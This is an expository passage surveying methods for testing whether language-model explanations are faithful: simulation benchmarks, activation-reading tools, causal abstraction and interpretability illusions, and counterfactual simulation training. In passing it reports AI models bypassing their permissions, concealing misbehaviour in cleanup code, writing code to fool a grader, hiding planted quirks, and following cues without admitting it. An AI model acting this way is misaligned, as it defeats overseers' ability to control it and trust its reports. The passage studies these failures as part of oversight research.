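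An explanation can also produce uplift by leaking the answer. This is easiest when the simulator has to predict the answer to the original question, which the explanation may state. Altering the question removes that leak, but others remain possible. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which a model answers calculus questions and the "explanations" are passages from a calculus course. If the model usually gets calculus right, the passages help a simulator predict its answers, even though their author knew nothing about the model.

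The ALMANACS benchmark has two defences against this. Its yes/no questions have no objective answers and cover topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The simulator never receives an explanation for the question whose answer it has to predict. GPT-4, acting as the simulator, received ten similar questions with the target model's answers and explanations, and had to predict the probability that the target model would answer "yes" to a new question.

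Mills and colleagues found that none of the four kinds of explanation they tested reliably improved predictions of two small models' behaviour. The explanations were the model's own reasoning, similar questions with different answers, and two ways of marking influential words. They measured prediction error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. For one model, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

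GPT-4 might have failed to use good explanations, so the researchers also tested it on an artificial model whose formula they knew. A vague but correct description of the formula reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of a simple formula. But the two target models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so this early result is weak evidence of how well newer models explain themselves.

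### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. Their measure allows for the fact that a simulator with a high baseline has less room to improve. If A₀ is the simulators' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

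For Qwen 3 32B, an open model, explanations raised accuracy from 71.18 to 81.44 per cent. The NSG is 0.1026 / 0.2882, or about 36 per cent, so explanations removed a little over a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative NSG means explanations made the predictions worse. The measure becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is high. At a baseline of 95 per cent, a chance difference of one point in accuracy moves the NSG by 20 points.

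The questions came from seven datasets. Most asked the target model to classify a person from a short description, such as by predicting whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon resign. To get an altered version of a question, the researchers looked for another real record that differed in at most two features, because editing the descriptions can produce incoherent patient records or job histories. They used 7,000 such pairs, 18 target models and five simulators.

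Explanations helped on average for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5.2 at 34.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 at 28.4 per cent. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

Some errors were unavoidable because the target models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and estimated that a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement.

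The averages also don't show how much the NSG varied by topic. It was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent, so the simulators would have done better without its explanations.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five simulators to the wrong prediction. Among the ten models for which they list figures, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who took that principle seriously would have been confident that it would also continue with the genders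 swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

### Changing the questions and the form of the explanation

The result of a simulation test also depends on how researchers alter the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares seven ways of altering yes/no questions of general knowledge. In three, a language model wrote the new question freely. The other four each made a specific kind of change: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantity (from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"), adding a background fact, or contradicting an assumption in the question.

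Explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as simulators by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from the simulators guessing more often, since they could decline to predict. The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and their accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with explanations. Each condition had 700 predictions, 100 for each type of question. If we treat the two conditions as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

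People's accuracy depended much more on the type of question than on whether they saw an explanation. Without explanations, they predicted 82 per cent of answers correctly when only a quantity had changed and 36 per cent when the new question contradicted an assumption. Explanations changed accuracy by at most 6 points on any type, and lowered it by 2 points on one set of freely written questions.

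Participants' confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant's written comment shows that they inferred from this that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. Such a large rise in confidence with so little improvement in accuracy may do more harm than good to someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

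Their second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), kept the questions the same and varied the form of the explanation. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, the simulator, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations were feature attributions put into words, such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentence", followed by the sentence that had most influenced the answer. Others were the models' own accounts of their reasons.

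| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The influential passages, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
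| The model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

These gains are net figures. For Llama 3 8B, written reasoning corrected 332 of 1,204 predictions and made 43 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 289, or 24.0 points.

Written reasoning does not necessarily reveal the most about how a model works. The instructions that Hong and Roth print for the simulator contain the two questions, the answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or summarises the passage can help simply by supplying facts. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning mentioned that the passage describes only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

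Two of their control experiments suggest how large this effect is. Quoting the most influential sentence from the passage improved predictions of Llama's answers by 16.9 points, and quoting a random sentence still improved them by 4.5. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of its benefit didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model being predicted.

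The choice of simulator also matters. With GPT-5-mini as the simulator, adding the key word to an explanation that already gave the influential sentence cut the gain for Llama by about half. With DeepSeek-R1, both explanations gained 3.9 points, so the apparent harm from adding the word was specific to GPT-5-mini.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users were more helpful than their chains of thought. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because these chains of thought averaged 722 words, while the "reasoning" in Hong and Roth's study was a summary of about 33 words.

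### Tools that read activations

Anything that tells a simulator about the target model can take this test, including the output of an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims about the effects of edits to test three tools that read activations. The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one of the tools up to five times:

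| Tool | What the simulator chooses | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A stretch of the transcript and a question in plain English | An answer from a model trained to answer questions about activations |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Up to 32 positions in the transcript | An English description of the activations at each position |
| Sparse autoencoder | Up to 32 positions in the transcript | The 15 most active features at each position, with automatically written labels |

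The simulator could read from the target model but could not change its prompt or activations. Editing the prompt would have let it run the experiment whose result it had to predict, and altering the activations would have come close to that. This rule excludes some important methods, such as *steering*, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. To measure uplift, the researchers compared each tool with a baseline in which the simulator saw only the transcript.

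Their main score is the AUROC, the probability that the simulator rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They repeated the test on Gemma-3-27B with two other simulators:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
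| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the simulators, and two of them made Gemini significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering, and when the researchers put back the claims that their quality filters had removed. Allowing more or fewer consultations and leaving Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings overnight also made no difference.

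The tools' output did affect the simulator's predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended the model MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must respond in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the simulator correctly lowered its estimated probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25.

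But the same tool misled the simulator about "xqc", the channel name that Gemma had copied from another tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the simulator concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. The simulator's estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder mostly made the simulator less likely to predict that an edit would change the behaviour. The simulator's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't.

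The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour (0.6 per cent). Searching the descriptions of every position in the transcripts, not just those the simulator had picked, raised the figure to 1.2 per cent. Weaker hints appeared for 47 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour and 30 per cent of those that didn't, but they gave the simulator almost no information that it couldn't get from the transcript. Combining them with its original predictions improved the AUROC by 0.001.

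Tools of the same kinds have done well in *auditing games*, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide a quirk and then measure whether a tool helps an investigator find it. One such model keeps a secret word. A successful strategy is to read the activations just before the model responds and look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This works because the fine-tuning planted that concept. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is part of the prompt, so the tool reports it alongside the rest of the prompt. The tools rarely show which part led to the behaviour, which is what the investigator needs to know. Success at finding planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary behaviour.

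Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result doesn't settle what the tools are worth:

- Anyone who can send prompts to the model can run CHIVE's edits. People mostly use these tools when no such check is available, for example to find out whether a model privately suspected a test.
- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation in the activations.
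- In practice, investigators can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in this test.
- All three tools read activations. The missing causal link may be visible only in the model's weights, or it may be in the activations but need a better tool to extract it.

They still consider the result a bad sign for the harder cases. That seems right, because a tool's record on questions with known answers is one of the few reasons to trust it on questions without them. But the test can't show how far the tools fell short, since nobody knows how well a simulator could do without running the edits.

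### How much of the score belongs to the explanation

The score depends on both the explanation and the simulator, and a strong simulator may not need the explanation. For example, if a simulator can already guess that Gemma's mistake comes from the parameter names, a correct explanation of the mistake doesn't raise the score. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent with explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4 to 84.2. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, which gives an NSG of 34 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Gemini. The comparison is approximate because Gemini made predictions for fewer pairs.

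A weak simulator may be unable to use a correct explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but no person could predict anything by reading them. Even the explanation "names that suggest a range mislead Gemma" is useful only to a simulator that can tell whether "ceiling" and "floor" suggest a range. A score of zero can mean that the explanation is wrong, redundant or too hard to use. Testing the simulator on an explanation known to be good, as Mills and colleagues did, helps rule out the last possibility.

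When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the same explanations improved the predictions of the weakest simulators and worsened those of the strongest. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Relying on them could do little to reduce the accuracy of a simulator that would otherwise have guessed.

Uplift can also come from correcting a simulator's biases. In the NSG study, when the target model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. Any text that makes the original answer seem well founded might produce some of that improvement. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from averages of 30 to 36 per cent. That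 drop may reflect privileged access, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could have supplied.

A false explanation can predict well if the factor it cites usually changes along with the real cause. Suppose a model approves loans based only on income, but its explanation cites education. In 100 altered applications taken from real records, both education and income change in 40, only education in 10, only income in 10, and neither in 40. The model's decision changes in the 50 cases where income does. Without the explanation, a simulator that always predicts no change in the decision is right in 50 cases. A simulator that uses the explanation predicts a change whenever education changes, and is right in 80. The false explanation therefore reduces the errors from 50 to 20, an NSG of 60 per cent.

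Real records are particularly prone to this problem because they preserve real-world correlations. The explanation gives the wrong prediction for all 20 applications in which only one of the two features changes, so testing it on those would reveal the flaw, but in a test set drawn at random they are outnumbered four to one.

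## Testing claims about a model's internal workings

Two networks can both add three numbers correctly every time, even if one starts by adding the first two and the other starts by adding the last two. Changing the input can't distinguish them, because both always give the right total. The claim that a network starts with the first two numbers is about a step inside it, so a test has to change something inside the network.

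Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such tests because researchers can read every activation exactly, overwrite any of them and run the network again. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers therefore avoid the usual problem of unobservable causes. However, a network has an enormous number of activations, and nobody knows beforehand which of them correspond to the steps in an explanation.

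### Three ways to intervene on activations

Researchers mostly use three interventions. Each changes the network's activations at some point and leaves the prompt, the weights and all computation before that point the same. The network then recomputes everything after that point from the altered activations.

| Intervention | What the researchers change | Claim under test | Result that would refute it |
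|---|---|---|---|
| *Ablation* | They delete a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero | The behaviour needs this component | The behaviour continues |
| *Activation patching* | They replace a component's activations with those from a run on another prompt | This component carries the information that differs between the two prompts | The output stays as it was |
| *Steering* | They add a vector to the activations | This direction represents a concept that influences the behaviour | The behaviour changes no more than it does with a random vector of the same length |

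*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activations with the stored ones. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

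Researchers often compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on one group of prompts from the average on another. The experiment that changed the rhyme in the "rabbit" couplet also used steering.

As with prompt edits, a negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which backup components, inactive in normal use, took over when researchers ablated another component. So the ablated component may still have caused the behaviour in the original run. Researchers can also delete everything outside a proposed circuit. If the output changes, the circuit isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

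### Causal abstraction

An explanation of a network's internal workings usually describes several steps and how they fit together. Geiger and colleagues test such an explanation by writing it as a small structural causal model and matching each of its variables to some of the network's activations. They then run both on one input, but replace a variable's value and the matching activations with those from a second input. The small model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the two always give the same output after such a swap.

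Suppose the small model first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z, and the hypothesis is that the network stores S at a location L. The test takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. In the small model, compute S from the source, and use it with z from the base to get an output.
2. Run the network on the source and store the activations at L.
3. Run the network on the base, but with the stored activations at L.
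4. Compare the two outputs.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the small model gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it passes. If it outputs 9, L does not hold x + y. (It might hold only z, since 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.)

These are the numbers that Geiger and colleagues use, and they show why one swap isn't enough. Each source number is 3 more than the base number in the same place, so a network that stores y + z or x + z at L would also output 12. Using (2, 4, 7) as the source separates the possibilities:

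| What the network stores at L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| z alone | 9 | 10 |
| The total, or all three numbers separately | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The formal definition therefore requires the outputs to agree for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely meet this requirement, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim for large models as only *approximate* causal abstraction. The usual score, called *interchange intervention accuracy* or swap accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the small model's prediction.

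Swapping activations gives stronger evidence than *probing*, in which researchers train a small model to read a value such as x + y from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the rest of the network never uses that value, whereas a swap changes the output only if a later part of the network depends on the swapped activations.

### What the tests have found

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, typically short phrases such as "years, specifically four-digit years". They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, half of them chosen because the neuron responded strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations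 on new sentences. Only 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fit the explanations activated the neurons, and the explanations missed half of all the words and phrases that did.

The original score could miss such errors because it used so few texts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is half wrong, but it will probably get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random texts.

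Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. If a group of neurons represents years, then copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places. Except on numbers, neurons chosen for their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept did much better, so the tasks could detect neurons that mattered.

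The problem may lie partly in choosing to explain single neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour as the neuron's explanation implied. Ambiguous wording is also a problem. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that a neuron will respond to question marks.

More recent work looks for combinations of activations instead of single neurons. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without error. They tested at each of the model's 12 layers whether some combination of activations held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

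The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had added them all by layer 11. In between, no hypothesis about a single number or a sum of two was fully accurate. The hypothesis for x + y did better than those for the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. The hypothesis that a layer holds the total was fully accurate at every layer, even the first, where the network had not yet added any of the numbers. As in the table above, swapping all three numbers has the same effect as swapping their total, so passing this test gives no evidence about how the network adds them.

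Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network works differently on different inputs, and they assign each input to the small model that suits it. They measure an explanation's *strength* by the share of inputs it covers without using the trivial hypothesis. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". When every swap had to succeed, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

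The drawback of this improvement is that the procedure chooses the inputs for each model by looking at which swaps succeeded, and lists them without a rule for what they have in common. That is close to the circular claim that Gemma errs on the kind of prompts Gemma errs on. Pîslar and colleagues also found that if they required a swap accuracy of only 80 per cent, every candidate covered all 64 inputs, so a researcher who accepted that threshold could not have told the candidates apart. A swap can easily give the expected answer by luck, because the answer is always true or false.

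### Several explanations that pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

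They searched in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* They listed the network's possible circuits, deleted everything outside each one and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each survivor, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logical operations consistent with their activations. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.
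- *Algorithm first.* They took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps with perfect swap accuracy. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The searches were repeated on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

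These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference many readers wouldn't care about. The 45,543 readings also passed only a weaker test, which didn't involve swapping values. But in the XOR network, two different algorithms both passed the swap test perfectly, so the problem would remain under a more lenient count.

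It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might disappear in much larger models, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Larger networks spread most concepts over many neurons, so matching variables to single neurons often fails. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a more general swap, in which researchers transform the activations into new coordinates, swap the values of some coordinates and transform the result back. A common method, *distributed alignment search*, uses a rotation as the transformation and adjusts it until the swaps give the outputs that the small model predicts.

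A rotation is a linear transformation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible transformation, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof relies on a few assumptions, chiefly that different inputs never produce identical activations and that, at each layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output. Roughly, the transformation can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and map the result to activations that produce that answer, so the network passes the test because of computation done by the transformation.

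In one experiment, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm under test works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With a powerful non-linear transformation, this algorithm reached 100 per cent swap accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Linear transformations came close only on a fully trained model.

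The proof shows only that a suitable transformation exists. Researchers may be unable to learn it from limited data, and it may fail on new inputs. In another task, one of the algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a transformation that wasn't powerful enough. But the perfect scores on random models came from examples kept out of training, so memorisation can't explain those scores.

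### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Restricting the search to linear transformations doesn't remove every problem. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that takes a number x and computes three activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it always returns x. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect if it changed but is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third.

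Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two activations equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third activation would also have given 5. The patch has used the difference in the first activation to make the second nonzero, which makes it look as if these two activations carry the number. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

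They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They measured how far each patch shifted the model's scores from the right name towards the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the model scores the two names equally on average, and above that it tends to score the wrong name higher.

| What they patched | Shift in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations inside part of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
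| One direction there, found by search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the main stream that links the layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that a later step ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

They suggest comparing the third and fifth rows as a check. If a direction really carries the information, removing the part of it that later steps ignore should make little difference.

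Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, show that this check can reject a genuine explanation. In the small network, the third activation carries the number, and patching it from 5 into 1 gives 5. If the part of that direction that can't affect the output is removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so the genuine direction would also count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' check. Wu and colleagues regard the phenomenon as a fact about the geometry of networks. They also consider a patch that changes 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, since their own method often changes more than 80 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that kind of objection by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes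 the answer alone.

The two sides agree about what the network does after a patch but disagree about whether this reveals how it normally works. Wu and colleagues' example shows that the proposed check isn't reliable by itself. The first row of the table is better evidence for an illusion in GPT-2. Replacing every activation in that part of the layer also replaces the disputed direction, but it didn't push the model towards the wrong name. The direction could still carry the information if something else in that part of the layer normally cancelled it out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely.

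### Activations the network never produces

Patching the first two activations worked by setting the second to 2, although it is always 0 in normal use. Many interventions produce combinations of activations that no input would. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such combinations with three popular methods, including distributed alignment search and steering-style patches that add an average difference. They also cite experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by up to 15.

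They built a small example of how this can mislead. A network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, where the h's are the activations it receives:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Inactive |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Inactive |
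| Class B, first input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Inactive |
| Class B, second input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Inactive |
| Class B, first input, after steering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Active |

The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B input changes the network's output to class A, but only through the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. The experiment therefore shows how to control the network, but it doesn't confirm that the direction represents the class or show how the network normally recognises class A.

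An intervention that produces unusual activations can still support a claim about the network's output if those activations differ from normal ones only in ways that don't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention can look harmless in one context and cause an error in another, so testing it in a single context isn't enough.

They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their normal range, and they adapt an earlier training method that penalises such movement. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without lowering swap accuracy. In a simulated task, transformations that stayed closer to the normal range also worked better on new classes. Staying close reduces the risk that an unused part of the network produces the result, but does not eliminate it.

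### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to restrict the transformations. If only linear ones are allowed, Sutter and colleagues' proof no longer applies, and a high score is harder to get. However, there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear search may miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the explanation scores just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the network learned.

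Méloux and colleagues discuss two other responses. Researchers can state what an explanation is for and accept any that serves that purpose, or they can accept that several explanations may be valid at once. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Adding further criteria may also help, but in these experiments preferring simpler circuits did not narrow the candidates to one.

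Whether the choice of explanation matters depends on how someone plans to use it. A person who only wants to predict the output of the XOR network can use any of the explanations. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the neurons responsible needs one that also predicts the effect of the deletion, because if two circuits each produce the behaviour, deleting part of one may leave the other working. Even if a network has a single underlying explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, a test that many incompatible explanations pass can't identify it.

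### What a model "believed" or "knew"

Safety reports on language models sometimes include claims about a model's state of mind. Karvonen and colleagues quote Anthropic's claim that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". The evidence for such claims is often a tool's description of the model's activations. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions that activations must meet to represent something, and carrying information about it is only the first.

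Such claims also tend to imply a counterfactual. In the earlier case of the agent that bypassed its permissions, the reassuring claim is that it would have held back if it had not seen the bypass as legitimate. The developers could test this by steering:

1. Collect the agent's activations on prompts that clearly allow such an action and on prompts that clearly forbid it.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a vector for "legitimate".
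3. Return the agent to the moment before it acted, subtract the vector from its activations, and let it continue 30 times.
4. Do the same with a random vector of the same length, and compare how often the agent gets round its permissions.

If the agent does so in 25 of 30 runs with the random vector and 3 of 30 with the real one, the reassuring claim has some support. The real vector could still have worked for another reason, such as making the agent more cautious in general or pushing its activations outside their normal range. Applying the vector to tasks where permissions don't matter would help rule out general caution.

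If the rate doesn't fall, either the agent's view of its permissions made no difference or the vector failed to change that view. The developers could find out which by asking the steered agent whether the action is allowed. If it now answers no but gets round its permissions just as often, the reassuring claim is probably false.

Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers often read a model's activations after it has acted. If the activations suggest concealment only once the cleanup code is finished, the model may have recognised what the code did without having written it to conceal anything. To support a claim about why the model wrote the code, researchers need to read the activations from before it started writing and intervene at that point.

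## Training models to pass the counterfactual test

Developers can also use the counterfactual test as a training signal, by rewarding a model for explanations that let someone predict its behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give an example with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The question was how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. The pull would double, but a comment beside the option "four times as much" marked it as correct. The model chose that option and wrote in its chain of thought only that it was the correct answer. After training, the model worked out that the pull would double, wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", and followed it anyway. The answer is still wrong, but a reader can now tell that the model would have answered differently without the comment.

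### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts's method rewards a model for admitting that it followed a cue, and takes no position on whether it should have. It works as follows:

1. The researchers pair each question with a counterfactual version. In one form of the training, the original contains a planted cue and the counterfactual doesn't. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most.
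2. The target model answers both questions.
3. A simulator reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts its answer to the counterfactual. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, shows whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites it. For a question with a cue, the new version says outright that the cue influenced the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
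5. The target model trains on both the successful and the failed reasoning, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

The last step uses a *contrastive loss*, which pushes the model towards good examples and away from bad ones. For a question x, with good reasoning and answer (r⁺, y⁺) and bad reasoning and answer (r⁻, y⁻), the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε).

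The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the good version, and the second shrinks as it becomes less likely to write the bad one. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so those cases count most.

Rewriting matters because a model's own chains of thought rarely mention that it followed a cue. Hase and Potts also tried plain reinforcement learning, which samples eight chains of thought per question and rewards the successful ones. It took more than ten hours to reach a score that training with rewriting reached in two, and it lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words.

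For cues, the simulator's score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it recognises and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly leaves alone. A simulator that labelled every answer as influenced would therefore score zero. On exam questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers it recognised rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The improvement carried over to six cues absent from the training data. A smaller model trained on exam questions also improved on science, medical and moral questions.

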